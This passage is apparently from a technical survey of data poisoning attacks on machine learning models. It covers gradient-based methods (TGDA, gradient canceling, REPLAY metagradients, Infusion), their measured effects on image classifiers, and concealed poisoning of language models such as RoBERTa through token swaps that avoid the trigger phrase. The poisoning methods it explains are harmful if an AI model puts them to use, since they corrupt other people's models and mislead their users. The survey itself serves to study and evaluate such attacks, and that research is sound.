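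Earlier attacks had optimized one poisoning point at a time. Lu and colleagues trained a second network to produce all the poison together. Its parameters $\theta$ receive the attacker's gradient by one more application of the chain rule:

$$\frac{dA}{d\theta} = \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{dA}{dx_j},$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th poisoned image. They first trained this generator to reproduce ordinary training images, which keeps the poison looking natural. Omitting this stage also made the attack weaker. Because the attacker adjusts one generator, the running time doesn't increase with the number of poisoned images.

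They compared TGDA with the unrolled attack from 2017 on the full set of handwritten digits. Each attack added poison equal to 3% of the training set, and the victim then trained from scratch on everything:

| Victim | Accuracy lost, 2017 attack | Time | Accuracy lost, TGDA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.53 points | 27 hours | 2.79 points | 1.1 hours |
| Fully connected network | 0.37 points | 239 hours | 1.50 points | 15 hours |
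| Convolutional network | 0.09 points | 2,153 hours | 1.11 points | 75 hours |

TGDA was much faster and harmed the networks more, but the harm was still small for the amount of poison. It did better on CIFAR-10, where it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. MetaPoison, adapted to reduce overall accuracy, lowered it by about 2 points on the same network. In 2025, an attack using exact gradients did more damage to a different CIFAR-10 network.

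The best surrogate in these experiments also differed from the one in the 2017 tests, where a linear surrogate had transferred better on small datasets. Here, poison made on the convolutional network lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points and of the fully connected network by 1.47, while poison made on logistic regression lowered the accuracy of the two networks by only 0.12 and 0.27 points. Whether a simple or complex surrogate works better therefore seems to depend on the attack and the data.

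### Choosing the damaged model first

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) builds on the KKT attack of Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, which chooses badly performing target parameters $w$ before looking for the poison. Lu, Kamath and Yu get these parameters by directly altering a trained model's weights to lower its accuracy, within a limit on the total relative change.

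Let $\bar g$ be the average training gradient of the clean data at the target, and $\varepsilon$ the number of poisoned points divided by the number $n$ of clean ones. Gradient canceling solves

$$\min_{x_1, \dots, x_{\varepsilon n}} \; \frac12 \Big\lVert\, \bar g + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{\varepsilon n} \nabla_w \ell(w; x_j, y_j) \Big\rVert^2 .$$

If the minimum is zero, the poison exactly balances the clean data at the target. If $r$ is the vector inside the norm, the gradient for each point $j$ is $\tfrac1n M_j^\top r$. As in gradient matching, only one mixed product remains, and each update takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient calculation. Unlike in gradient matching, $r$ includes the clean data and the gradients' sizes, so its length measures how far the poison is from balancing the clean data.

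In the one-parameter regression, suppose the attacker wants a slope of 0.5 and the poisoning point has label $-1$. Setting the training gradient to zero at that slope gives $x_c^2 + 2x_c - 7 = 0$, so placing the point at $x_c \approx 1.83$ produces the target exactly. For a slope of $-0.5$, the equation becomes $x_c^2 - 2x_c + 25 = 0$, which has no real solution, so no position of that one point can produce the target. If the attacker may also choose the label, a point at $x_c = 1$ with label $-13$ produces that slope.

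For least-squares regression with unrestricted inputs and labels, Lu and colleagues show that any positive amount of poison can reach any target. Classification is different because each poisoned example can pull only so hard in some directions. For binary logistic regression, take the inner product of the balance condition with $w$. Each poisoned example then contributes

$$-\frac{t}{1+e^t},$$

where $t$ is the model's score for the example, with its sign reversed for negative labels. This is never below about $-0.28$, however extreme the input. The poison can therefore balance the clean data only if

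$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{w^\top \bar g}{0.28} \;\approx\; 3.6\, w^\top \bar g .$$

If $w^\top \bar g = 0.1$, the attacker must add at least 36% as many points as the clean data contains. The calculation requires only the target and its gradient on the clean data, so the attacker can check a target before making any poison.

A similar bound applies to the last layer of a neural network. It can rule out a target, but it doesn't guarantee that enough poison will reach the target.

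In the experiments, the attacker added 3% poison and optimized images but not labels. Victims trained from scratch until convergence and lost this much accuracy, in percentage points:

| Data and victim | TGDA | Gradient matching | Gradient canceling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 2.8 | 3.3 | 23.0 |
| Digits, fully connected network | 1.5 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 1.1 | 2.0 | 9.6 |
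| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 13.7 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 13.2 |

TinyImageNet is a set of 100,000 small photographs. The targets for these networks were much too far away to reach with 3% poison, so the large losses came from moving only part of the way towards them. Lu and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks were poorly optimized, which had made networks look more robust than they were.

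Some of the advantage came from unrealistic inputs, because the digit experiments allowed poisoned pixels to go outside the range of the clean images. Keeping the pixels within that range reduced the losses to 11.3 points for logistic regression, 3.3 for the fully connected network and 5.9 for the convolutional one, still well above the TGDA results. All the attacks used the same random seed for the victim, so the table doesn't show how much the losses vary between training runs.

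### How much depends on the test conditions

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the success of poisoning methods depended strongly on the testing setup, and they proposed a common benchmark. Geiping and colleagues used an early version of the benchmark and reported that gradient matching clearly outperformed other attacks on CIFAR-10.

The MetaPoison experiments show how far success can change while the dataset stays the same:

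| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Images altered | Victim | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | 25 (0.05%) | Fine-tuned from weights known to the attacker | 100% |
| MetaPoison | 500 (1%) | Trained from scratch | 40–90% |
| MetaPoison | 250 (0.5%) | Trained by Google's Cloud AutoML service | Over 15% |
| Feature collision | Up to 10% | Trained from scratch | 0% |

Feature collision alters a training image until a network represents it almost identically to the target. This can work when the victim model keeps that network's features and is retrained only lightly, but a network trained from scratch learns new features, and the two images may not be close in those. A high success rate in fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work when the victim is trained from scratch. The fine-tuning test also omitted the colour shifts, so the attack succeeded there with fewer images and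 fewer kinds of change.

The size of the training set also affects how well poisoning works, even when the share of poison stays the same. Lu and colleagues held that share at 3% while increasing the number of clean digits, and two earlier attacks became less effective. Results from 100 or 1,000 training examples, common in the early work, probably overstate how effective the same methods would be on a full dataset.

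### When the attacker can alter all the data

Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that ordinary adversarial examples can be more effective than methods designed for poisoning. The attacker computes each perturbation against one fixed, trained network, as in an evasion attack, then gives the altered images to a victim as training data. This requires no derivative through training, which seems to weaken the case for approximating the bilevel gradient when the attacker can alter the entire training set.

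Such an attacker solves a different inner problem. The victim minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w; x_i + \delta_i, y_i),$$

with no sum over clean examples. An attacker who adds a few points has to overcome the clean data's pull on the parameters. With everything altered, that pull is gone, and the balance condition involves only gradients that the attacker controls. The perturbations can add a pattern that predicts the label in every training image. A network can then fit the altered data by learning the pattern and fail on clean images, where the pattern is missing.

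Even a small proportion of clean data can lead a network to learn the real features, and adding poisoned data doesn't remove the clean data. If an attacker doubles the size of a dataset by adding poisoned points, half of the result is still clean. When Lu and colleagues did this with systematically mislabeled handwritten digits, their two networks lost only about 0.1 points of accuracy. An attack that works when the whole dataset is altered is therefore poor evidence of what an attacker could do with control of 1% of the data.

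Altering all of the training data is realistic mainly for its owner. A person might perturb photographs before publishing them so that nobody can train a useful model on them. Researchers call these images "unlearnable examples". The owner has to choose the perturbations before knowing how anyone will train on the images, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues have criticized this kind of protection for giving a false sense of security.

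## Exact gradients through whole training runs, from 2025

The attacks on deep networks between 2019 and 2023 either dropped part of the gradient or used a formula whose assumptions the networks didn't meet. In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues computed the exact gradient through a complete training run, using little memory. They call it a metagradient, the gradient of a trained model's output with respect to any continuous part of its training setup, such as the pixels of a training image, the learning rates or the weights of examples. They also found that the exact gradient through a standard training run is often useless, so they had to change the training procedure before using it for poisoning.

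### Recreating the states of training in reverse order

Their algorithm, REPLAY, uses the backward recursion from the section on unrolling, extended to any optimizer. Let $u_t$ be the optimizer's state after $t$ steps, which includes the parameters and any running averages, such as a velocity. One training step is $u_{t+1} = h_t(u_t, x_c)$. The backward pass again carries a vector $a_t$ and a running total $s$, but $a_t$ is now the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the whole state:

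$$s \leftarrow s + \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top} a_{t+1}, \qquad a_t = \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial u_t}\right)^{\!\top} a_{t+1}.$$

For plain gradient descent, the two derivatives are $-\eta M_t$ and $I - \eta H_t$, which gives the earlier recursion. Standard software computes both products by differentiating a single training step.

The recursion needs the states in reverse order. REPLAY saves a few of them and recreates the others by training again from the nearest earlier saved state. This works only if training is deterministic, so the starting weights, batches, data augmentation and every other random choice must be the same each time.

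The saved states form a tree. REPLAY divides the run into $k$ segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then divides the last segment in the same way, and continues until it reaches single steps. After using the states in a segment, it deletes them and moves to the segment before. With $k = 2$ and eight states, numbered 0 to 7, the procedure is:

1. Train from state 0 to state 7, saving states 4 and 6 on the way.
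2. Use states 7 and 6 in the backward pass, then delete them.
3. Retrain from state 4 to recreate state 5. Use states 5 and 4, then delete them.
4. Retrain from state 0 to state 3, saving state 2. Use states 3 and 2, then delete them.
5. Retrain from state 0 to recreate state 1, and use states 1 and 0.

This takes 12 forward steps instead of 7, and the computer never holds more than four states. In general, REPLAY stores about $k\log_k T$ states and takes as many forward steps as $1 + \log_k T$ training runs. For a run of 1,024 steps, the costs are:

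| Method | Stored states | Forward steps, in training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Store every state | about 1,024 | 1 |
| REPLAY with $k = 2$ | 20 | 11 |
| REPLAY with $k = 32$ | 64 | 3 |

These formulas give upper limits. By the count used in the eight-state example, $k = 2$ needs at most 11 different states and about five runs' worth of steps.

The optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, so with two billion trainable parameters in 32-bit precision, each state takes 24 gigabytes. Storing 20 states instead of 1,024 reduces the memory needed from about 25 terabytes to 480 gigabytes. Unlike reversible learning, REPLAY needs neither momentum nor special arithmetic.

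The backward pass adds to the running time. Each backward step differentiates a calculation that already contains a gradient, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. The 2025 implementation also can't use the low-precision arithmetic and specialized software that speed up ordinary training. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, put the total running time for one gradient at three to five times that of training the model once.

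Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to models with up to two billion parameters, but in their largest experiments they differentiated only the last part of each training run. They chose training data for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and for fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B. They measured the effect of adding each example at one late step, so the gradient passed through about the last 325 of 3,125 steps for CLIP and the last 150 steps for Gemma. In the poisoning experiment, they differentiated the full run but used a much smaller network.

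### Correct gradients that mislead

Written out for plain gradient descent without a direct term, the attacker's gradient is

$$\frac{dA}{dx_c} = -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} M_t^\top\,(I - \eta H_{t+1})\cdots(I - \eta H_{T-1})\,\nabla_w A(w_T).$$

Hundreds or thousands of matrices multiply an early step's contribution to the gradient. As with truncation, these matrices shrink it where the curvature is positive and stretch it where the curvature is negative. In a direction with curvature $-10$ and a learning rate of 0.01, each matrix multiplies the vector by 1.1. After about 930 steps, a vector of initial size 1 becomes too large to store in 32-bit floating point.

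Engstrom and colleagues found that REPLAY often gave infinite values for standard training. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which applies the method using the software package bergson, also reports overflow over a full run and attributes it to carrying $a_t$ through every step without rescaling. Rescaling would keep the numbers finite, but the derivative could still be enormous. If the attacker's objective can change by only a few units and its slope is $10^{38}$, the first-order estimate can hold only for pixel changes of about $10^{-38}$ or smaller.

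Adam causes infinite values in another way. It divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. The usual remedy is to add a small constant inside the root. Ilyas and Engstrom used $10^{-6}$ for Gemma, which keeps the slope of the root from exceeding 500.

Finite gradients can mislead too. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, illustrate the problem with the function

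$$l(x) = 0.1\sin\!\left(\frac{xw}{\pi}\right) + \left(\frac{x}{10}\right)^2 + 0.1 .$$

The second term makes a broad bowl, and the first adds ripples of fixed height that become steeper as $w$ grows. Near $x = 5$, the slope of the bowl is 0.1. With $w = 100$, the exact slope of $l$ swings between about $-3.1$ and $3.3$, so its sign at any one point gives almost no information about which way the bowl rises.

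Something similar happens when training is chaotic, so that tiny changes at the start lead to very different results. Metz and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and differentiated through the run with respect to the settings of the optimizer, which was also a small neural network. Over a few training steps, the average loss during the run was a smooth function of those settings. Over more steps, it became a mixture of smooth and jagged regions, although nothing in the calculation was random. They picked the example from ten candidates to make the instability visible, and the loss was flat in many other directions, so the experiment shows that training can behave this way but not how often it does.

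Averaging the loss over small random changes to the settings smoothed out the jagged regions. But the exact gradients of individual runs still varied enormously at some settings, and that variance grew exponentially with the number of steps. Averaging the gradients of 100 runs reduces their random spread only tenfold, which does little to offset exponential growth.

Metz and colleagues note that in such cases it can be better to ignore the derivative and estimate the slope only from the losses measured after random changes to the inputs. These estimates don't explode, but they become poor when there are many inputs. An attacker who controls 1,000 colour images from CIFAR-10 can adjust 3,072,000 pixel values, so this method isn't promising for poisoning.

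### Three training runs to measure smoothness

Engstrom and colleagues instead looked for training procedures whose exact gradients are useful. They start from the usual notion of smoothness in optimization, which limits how fast a function's gradient can change. Checking that limit everywhere is impossible, so they check one direction $v$ with a small step $h$. Let $f(z)$ be the trained model's output when the training setup is $z$. Two successive moves give the slopes

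$$\Delta_1 = \frac{f(z + hv) - f(z)}{h}, \qquad \Delta_2 = \frac{f(z+2hv) - f(z+hv)}{h},$$

and their first measure of metasmoothness is $|\Delta_2 - \Delta_1|/h$. A small value means that the slope barely changes, so a gradient at the starting point is a good guide to what lies ahead.

In the one-parameter regression from earlier sections, suppose $f$ is the attacker's objective and the poisoning point moves from 1 to 1.1 and then to 1.2. The slopes of $f$ over these two steps are 0.0755 and 0.0823, so the measure is about 0.07. In the example with steep ripples, the two slopes could differ greatly and even have opposite signs.

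This measure requires three training runs and no metagradients, so an error in the gradient code can't affect it. But it depends on the chosen output, and a value such as 200 is hard to interpret. Their second measure compares the trained parameters directly. Let $w^{(0)}$, $w^{(1)}$ and $w^{(2)}$ be the parameters from the three runs, and let $d_i = |w^{(2)}_i - w^{(0)}_i|$ be the overall movement of parameter $i$. The score is

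$$\hat S = \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\; \operatorname{sign}\!\big(w^{(1)}_i - w^{(0)}_i\big)\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(w^{(2)}_i - w^{(1)}_i\big).$$

Each parameter counts positively if it moved in the same direction both times and negatively if it reversed, with more weight for parameters that moved further overall. The score is 1 if no parameter reversed. If the three runs ended at unrelated parameters, the score would be about 0 because the positive and negative terms would cancel. The middle run's value would lie between the other two for a third of the parameters, and these would have, on average, twice the weight of the rest.

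They applied the test to a ResNet-9, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10:

1. Pick 1,000 training images at random and draw a random change for every pixel.
2. Train once on the original images, once with the changes multiplied by $h$, and once with them multiplied by $2h$, keeping everything else the same.
3. Compute the score from the three sets of trained parameters.

Standard training procedures scored poorly on metasmoothness. Batch size affected the score, and wider networks scored higher. Networks also did better with batch normalization before the activation functions instead of after them, and with scaled-down final outputs. The smoothest procedures weren't always the most accurate, but they came close to the best accuracy. In the poisoning experiment, the metasmooth procedure reached 92.4% accuracy on clean data, compared with 92.8% for its standard counterpart.

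The test checks only one random direction, whereas an attacker follows the gradient, where the objective rises fastest and may also curve more. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack will work. But when Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to raise the validation loss under different training procedures, the score strongly predicted how far they could raise it. This result is better evidence for the test than its mathematical link to smoothness.

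Ilyas and Engstrom mention a simpler way to make training smooth. They train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The gradient then misses any effect the data had during those steps. An attacker using this method would therefore optimize the poison only for later training, much as MetaPoison does with its partly trained surrogates.

### Poisoning one image in forty

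For the poisoning experiment, Engstrom and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training images, 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. The attacker could alter 1,000 of the training images (2.5%) and aimed to lower accuracy on test images that the attacker never saw. The attacker knew the rest of the training data and the victim's learning algorithm.

This is a worst-case attack and was not designed to get past a human checker. The attacker could set every pixel to any valid value, however far from the original image, and could change the labels to any probability distribution over the ten classes. A label could therefore be partly "cat" and partly "truck", which many suppliers of training data would have no way to submit.

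The poison started as 1,000 ordinary training images. Each update then took four steps:

1. Train a new network on the clean and poisoned images, with new random starting weights and a new order of examples.
2. Measure its loss on a random batch of validation images.
3. Use REPLAY to differentiate that loss with respect to the poisoned images and labels.
4. Move every value by a fixed amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, then restore any invalid value to the permitted range.

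With batches of 250 images, one epoch takes 160 steps. The experiment's description gives 12 epochs, but the list of training settings gives 18, so each gradient passed through either 1,920 or 2,880 steps.

The attack reduced accuracy on 10,000 test images from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer neural network reaches on clean data. Gradient canceling, the strongest earlier attack, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in the same setting.

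The size of this advantage depends on the constraints placed on the attacks. Lu and colleagues had earlier reported that gradient canceling lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.7 points, with 3% added poison and a different network. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their requirement that poisoned images have valid pixel values. That requirement is realistic, so the comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that every earlier attack was ten times weaker under its original conditions. Lu and colleagues also optimized only the images, so some of the new attack's strength may come from changing labels as well.

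The main result comes from a victim that used the metasmooth procedure. A real attacker can't choose how the victim trains, so Engstrom and colleagues also added the finished poison to the training set of a standard ResNet-9, which differed in its pooling (how it summarizes neighbouring values), the position of batch normalization and the scale of its outputs. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so about 70% of the damage carried over to ordinary training. The metasmooth model therefore worked as a surrogate for the standard one, whose training isn't smooth enough for the attacker to optimize against directly.

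The poison also transferred between random seeds. Each accuracy measurement during the attack came from a new network, whose starting weights and order of examples had not been used to make the poison it trained on. The network's gradient contributed to the next update only after that measurement. Like the use of many surrogates in MetaPoison, varying the seed pushes the poison towards changes that work across runs.

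Poisoning 2.5% of the training images can therefore lower an ordinarily trained network's accuracy by about ten points, at least when the attacker knows the other 39,000 images and has a smooth surrogate of nearly the same architecture. The result is much weaker evidence about attackers who have to guess the architecture or use different data, because the experiment tested neither case.

### Predicting the effect of removing data

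The success of an attack shows that its gradients were useful, but not how accurate they were. Ilyas and Engstrom tested accuracy more directly with MAGIC, which applies REPLAY to the weights of training examples. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the loss on one test example with respect to the weight of training example $i$. Removing an example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so removing a set $S$ should change the test loss by about

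$$-\sum_{i \in S} g_i .$$

To test MAGIC, the researchers removed random sets of training examples, retrained, and compared the true losses with the ones MAGIC had predicted. They kept everything else about training the same, including the starting weights. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's predictions for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, fine-tuned by training a small set of added weights, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the earlier methods, EK-FAC and TRAK, did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss well.

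Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the measurement on new models. Ilyas is also an author of this paper, so it isn't an independent replication. The average rank correlations in the two papers were:

| Model and data | Source | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.96 | not listed |
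| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Chen and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2B, instruction data | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.97 | not listed |
| GPT-2-style model, short stories | Chen and colleagues | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The lower CIFAR-10 figures are probably more reliable, because they cover 500 test images and ten random seeds, whereas the original covered 50 test images. For the language model, the calculation covered only fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, not the earlier pre-training. The near-perfect scores on that model suggest that short fine-tuning is much closer to linear than training an image network from scratch. This fits the earlier advice from Schioppa and colleagues to use influence functions only for short fine-tuning.

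The prediction becomes less accurate as more data are removed because it is a linear approximation around the original dataset. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute the errors at larger removals to curvature, which even an exact first derivative cannot capture.

MAGIC's results only partly support the attacker's calculation. They are good evidence that the backward pass is correct, because gradients over pixels and over example weights use exactly the same vectors $a_t$ and differ only in the last product at each step. But random removals spread a change over many unrelated examples, while an attacker concentrates it in the direction with the largest effect. The objective may curve more in that direction, and these tests don't measure that curvature.

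MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each test prediction it explains exactly, so 500 predictions require 500 passes. Chen and colleagues use fewer passes by working with weighted sums of the test losses, since one pass can handle any such sum. With 50 passes for 500 images, their best method for this task reached a correlation of only 0.34 at 1% removal, and with 100 passes it reached 0.45. The number of passes is hardly a problem for attackers. An indiscriminate attacker's objective is already a sum over validation examples, so a single pass gives its exact gradient.

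Other researchers have started to use these tools. *GUILD* (2026), a method for collecting demonstrations for a policy to imitate, uses MAGIC to estimate how changing each demonstration's weight would affect the policy's performance on the target task. *MathaMAGICal* also finds that the estimates' validity depends on the training recipe, which supports the emphasis on metasmoothness. Neither paper repeats the poisoning attack, so the fall from 92% to 78% still needs independent confirmation.

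### One run or many

MAGIC predicts how one particular run would have ended with different data. To pose that question, Ilyas and Engstrom fix every random choice, and they call the task single-model attribution. The attacker usually can't know the victim's random choices and faces a range of possible runs. If $f$ is the result of a random run and $\hat f$ a fixed prediction, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

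$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big].$$

A better method can reduce the first part. The second is the natural variation between runs, which no prediction based only on the data can remove. Fixing the seed eliminates this variation, which is one reason the correlations in the table can be so high. Chen and colleagues used ten seeds, but they didn't test prediction across seeds, because they compared each model with retrained versions that shared its random choices.

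Ilyas and Engstrom point out that an accurate method for single runs also gives the average effect if the user averages its results over runs with different seeds. The poisoning experiment used this idea one run at a time. The approach depends on gradients that don't vary too much between runs. In the chaotic systems that Metz and colleagues studied, the average loss could be smooth even when a useful estimate of its gradient needed an impractical number of runs.

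Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) show in *F-INE* how much influence estimates can depend on chance. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images. An image received a high influence score when it came early in one run and a much lower score when it came later in the other. Three earlier methods, including Koh and Liang's influence functions, also identified different examples as most influential from run to run.

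They argue that even the average effect can hide important differences between runs. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who trains once will probably notice only the first effect, while someone who trains many times and keeps the best model will benefit more from the second.

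The same distinction matters for poisoning. An attack that lowers accuracy by 1 point in every run has the same average effect as one that lowers it by 10 points in a tenth of runs. If the victim trains five models independently and keeps the most accurate, the second attack succeeds only if all five runs are affected, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance, while the first still lowers accuracy by a point. Maximizing the average effect, as MetaPoison and the 2025 attack do, doesn't distinguish between the two.

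Panda and colleagues therefore define influence as a statistical test. One group of runs includes a set of examples, and the other leaves it out. The influence is large if an observer can easily tell from the results which group a run came from. In general, influence is described by a curve showing the tradeoff between false alarms and missed detections. They prove that when training consists of many similar steps, this curve approaches the one for telling apart two normal distributions of equal width whose means are $\mu$ standard deviations apart, so the single number $\mu$ describes the influence. With $\mu = 1$, the observer's best guess is right about 69% of the time, and with $\mu = 3$, about 93%.

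Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs. The f-INE algorithm estimates it from one run by comparing gradients at each step for batches with and without the examples in question. Because all the measurements come from a single run, they may miss differences that appear only when the starting weights change.

f-INE scores a set of examples that already exists. It doesn't say how to change their pixels, so it can't replace the metagradient in an attack. The underlying test could still help to evaluate finished poison, by training many victims with and without it and comparing the two distributions of accuracy instead of two single runs.

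## Gradients for training text in language models, 2021 to 2026

Text can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel can. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000. The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and computes everything else from the embeddings. An attacker can differentiate through training with respect to the embeddings, which gives a direction in which to move them. But a training corpus contains only text, so the attacker still has to use that direction to choose tokens.

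### Scoring a swap

Let $e_i$ be the embedding at position $i$ of a poisoned document, and $g_i$ the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to it. Replacing that token with one whose embedding is $e'$ changes the objective by approximately

$$(e' - e_i)^\top g_i .$$

Since $e_i^\top g_i$ is the same for every candidate, the attacker can rank the vocabulary by $e'^\top g_i$ alone. The attacker can therefore use one gradient to score every possible token at every position, with one dot product each, whereas trial and error would need a new training run for each swap.

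The score is a straight-line prediction, and a swap covers the whole distance between two embeddings at once. In the one-parameter regression from earlier sections, suppose the poisoning input is now 1 and can move only to one of four other values, as if they were tokens. The attacker's gradient is 0.072, which gives these predictions:

| New value | Predicted change in objective | Change after refitting |
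|---|---|---|
| −20 | −1.51 | +0.39 |
| 5 | +0.29 | +0.37 |
| 20 | +1.37 | +0.48 |
| 100 | +7.13 | +0.46 |

The value 100 scores highest, although 20 works slightly better. The value −20 scores lowest, with the wrong sign, but helps the attacker more than 5 does. An attacker changing pixels avoids such errors by taking short steps and recomputing the gradient. For tokens, the attacker can instead use the scores to shortlist candidates and then test each one.

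### Poison that doesn't mention its target

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues used such a shortlist in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020; conference version 2021). They wanted a model to make a chosen error whenever its input contained an ordinary phrase, such as a film title. Mislabelled examples containing the phrase would teach the model this error, but a defender could find them by searching for the phrase. The poisoned examples therefore had to work without sharing any token with the phrase.

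They approximated training by a single step. If $w_0$ is the current model and $w_1$ the model after one step on clean and poisoned data, the gradient for position $i$ is

$$g_i = -\eta\, M_i^\top\, \nabla_w A(w_1),$$

where $M_i$ is the mixed derivative for $e_i$. This is the unrolled gradient of MetaPoison with one step instead of two, so no Hessian-vector product remains. As in MetaPoison, the attacker averages over several clean models with different seeds and amounts of training, and also over random batches.

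The search replaces one token at a time. It takes the 50 tokens with the best first-order scores at a position, simulates one training step with each, and keeps the token that gives the best objective value. Wallace and colleagues added this test because the first-order score may be inaccurate. The test corrects for the size of the swap, but it still approximates training with a single step.

The sentiment classifier was RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, fine-tuned on 67,439 labelled phrases and sentences from film reviews. With 50 poisoned training examples that did not contain a film's title, the model labelled 49% of negative test sentences about that film as positive. Accuracy on ordinary validation data fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. When the 50 examples did contain the target phrase, the attack succeeded every time for all three phrases tested.

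Other tasks were harder to attack. A dialogue model produced negative text about a phone in nearly 20% of samples after training on 150 concealed examples. In translation from German, 150 examples caused a chosen mistranslation in just over 40% of test sentences, but the attacker had to repeat examples to reach that number. The poison examples could also share one word with the phrase. With more than 30 examples that openly showed the mistranslation, the attack worked every time.

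In all three tasks, open demonstrations were more effective than poemployed examples made with the gradient, whose advantage was concealment. The concealment was partial because the token swaps often left broken English. When Wallace and colleagues ranked the sentiment training data by how improbable a language model found each example, a defender had to inspect 622 of 6,970 examples to find 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. Ranking the examples by how close their internal representations in the model were to those of the misclassified sentences found 42 after 1,555 inspections, but this method requires knowing the trigger phrase. Stopping training early also reduced the damage but lowered accuracy somewhat.

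### Infusion: one solve for many documents

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, went back to the implicit formula. Their attacker doesn't add documents but edits a few existing ones, which need not show the desired behaviour. They replace the Hessian with the EK-FAC approximation $\hat G$ described in the section on influence functions, add damping, and solve once for

$$v = (\hat G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla_w A .$$

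For any training example $(x_c, y_c)$, the attacker's gradient is then

$$\frac{dA}{dx_c} = -\frac1n\, \nabla_{x_c}\Big[ v^\top \nabla_w \ell(w; x_c, y_c) \Big].$$

The term in brackets is a single number that measures how far the example's training gradient points along $v$. Standard software can differentiate it with respect to the input without storing the mixed derivative. One solve for $v$ is enough for all the documents the attacker wants to edit, as it is for several poisoning points.

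Rosser and colleagues also use influence scores to choose which examples to edit. They pick those with the most negative scores, which they describe as the examples whose removal would most reduce the loss on the desired output. Their printed formula gives such examples positive scores, so the sign convention is unclear. In a comparison of selection rules, however, picking the most negative scores worked much better than picking at random.

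Their main test used a small ResNet trained for ten epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each of 200 test images and each of the ten classes, they altered 100 training images (0.2%) to raise the probability of that class on that test image. They then took the model after nine epochs and repeated the last epoch with the altered images. The target class became more probable in all 2,000 trials, by 23 percentage points on average, and it was the top prediction in 37% of trials, up from 10%.

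The success rate is 10% before the attack begins because the ten targets for each image include the class the model already predicts. The attack changed the top prediction in 547 of the remaining 1,800 trials, or about 30%.

Rosser and colleagues call the altered images visually imperceptible, but their published settings don't establish this. They limit each pixel's change to 1.0 but don't give the pixel scale. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), that limit would permit any change. They also take 50 steps of size 0.001, so if no step moves a pixel by more than 0.001, the total change is at most 0.05. On the same 0-to-1 scale, that is about 13 of 256 brightness levels, compared with the limit of 8 in the MetaPoison experiments. If the pixels were rescaled before training, as is common, 0.05 would be a different change in brightness.

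Random noise with the same maximum change had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits matters. Replacing the 100 selected images with copies of the test image, labelled as the target class, generally worked better than Infusion, although Infusion came close in some trials.

Schioppa and colleagues had found that influence estimates soon lose accuracy as training continues, so repeating only the last epoch favours them. When Rosser and colleagues retrained for more epochs, up to all ten from scratch, the effect generally shrank.

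The edits also transferred only weakly between the ResNet and a simple convolutional network. In 300 trials, edits made on the simple network generally worked better on the ResNet than the reverse. For some pairs of classes, the target's probability rose by 20 to 50 percentage points, but the published maps show the best result from three test images for each pair, so a typical gain was smaller.

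### Embedding changes that no text can carry

The same paper has two experiments on language models, only one of which altered text. In the other, a transformer with 4.8 million parameters learned Caesar ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The attack was meant to make the model favour one shift when the prompt specified another. Rosser and colleagues selected 100 of 30,000 training examples (0.33%, not the 0.03% they print) and repeated the last epoch with the computed changes added directly to the embeddings.

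No text has those embeddings, so, as Rosser and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker who supplies documents could not carry out this attack. The experiment can still show the gradient's effect when changes are not restricted to actual tokens. Even without that restriction, the effect was weak against a confident model. In their example with a 29-letter alphabet, the target shift gained more than any other shift, but the model still strongly preferred the correct one.

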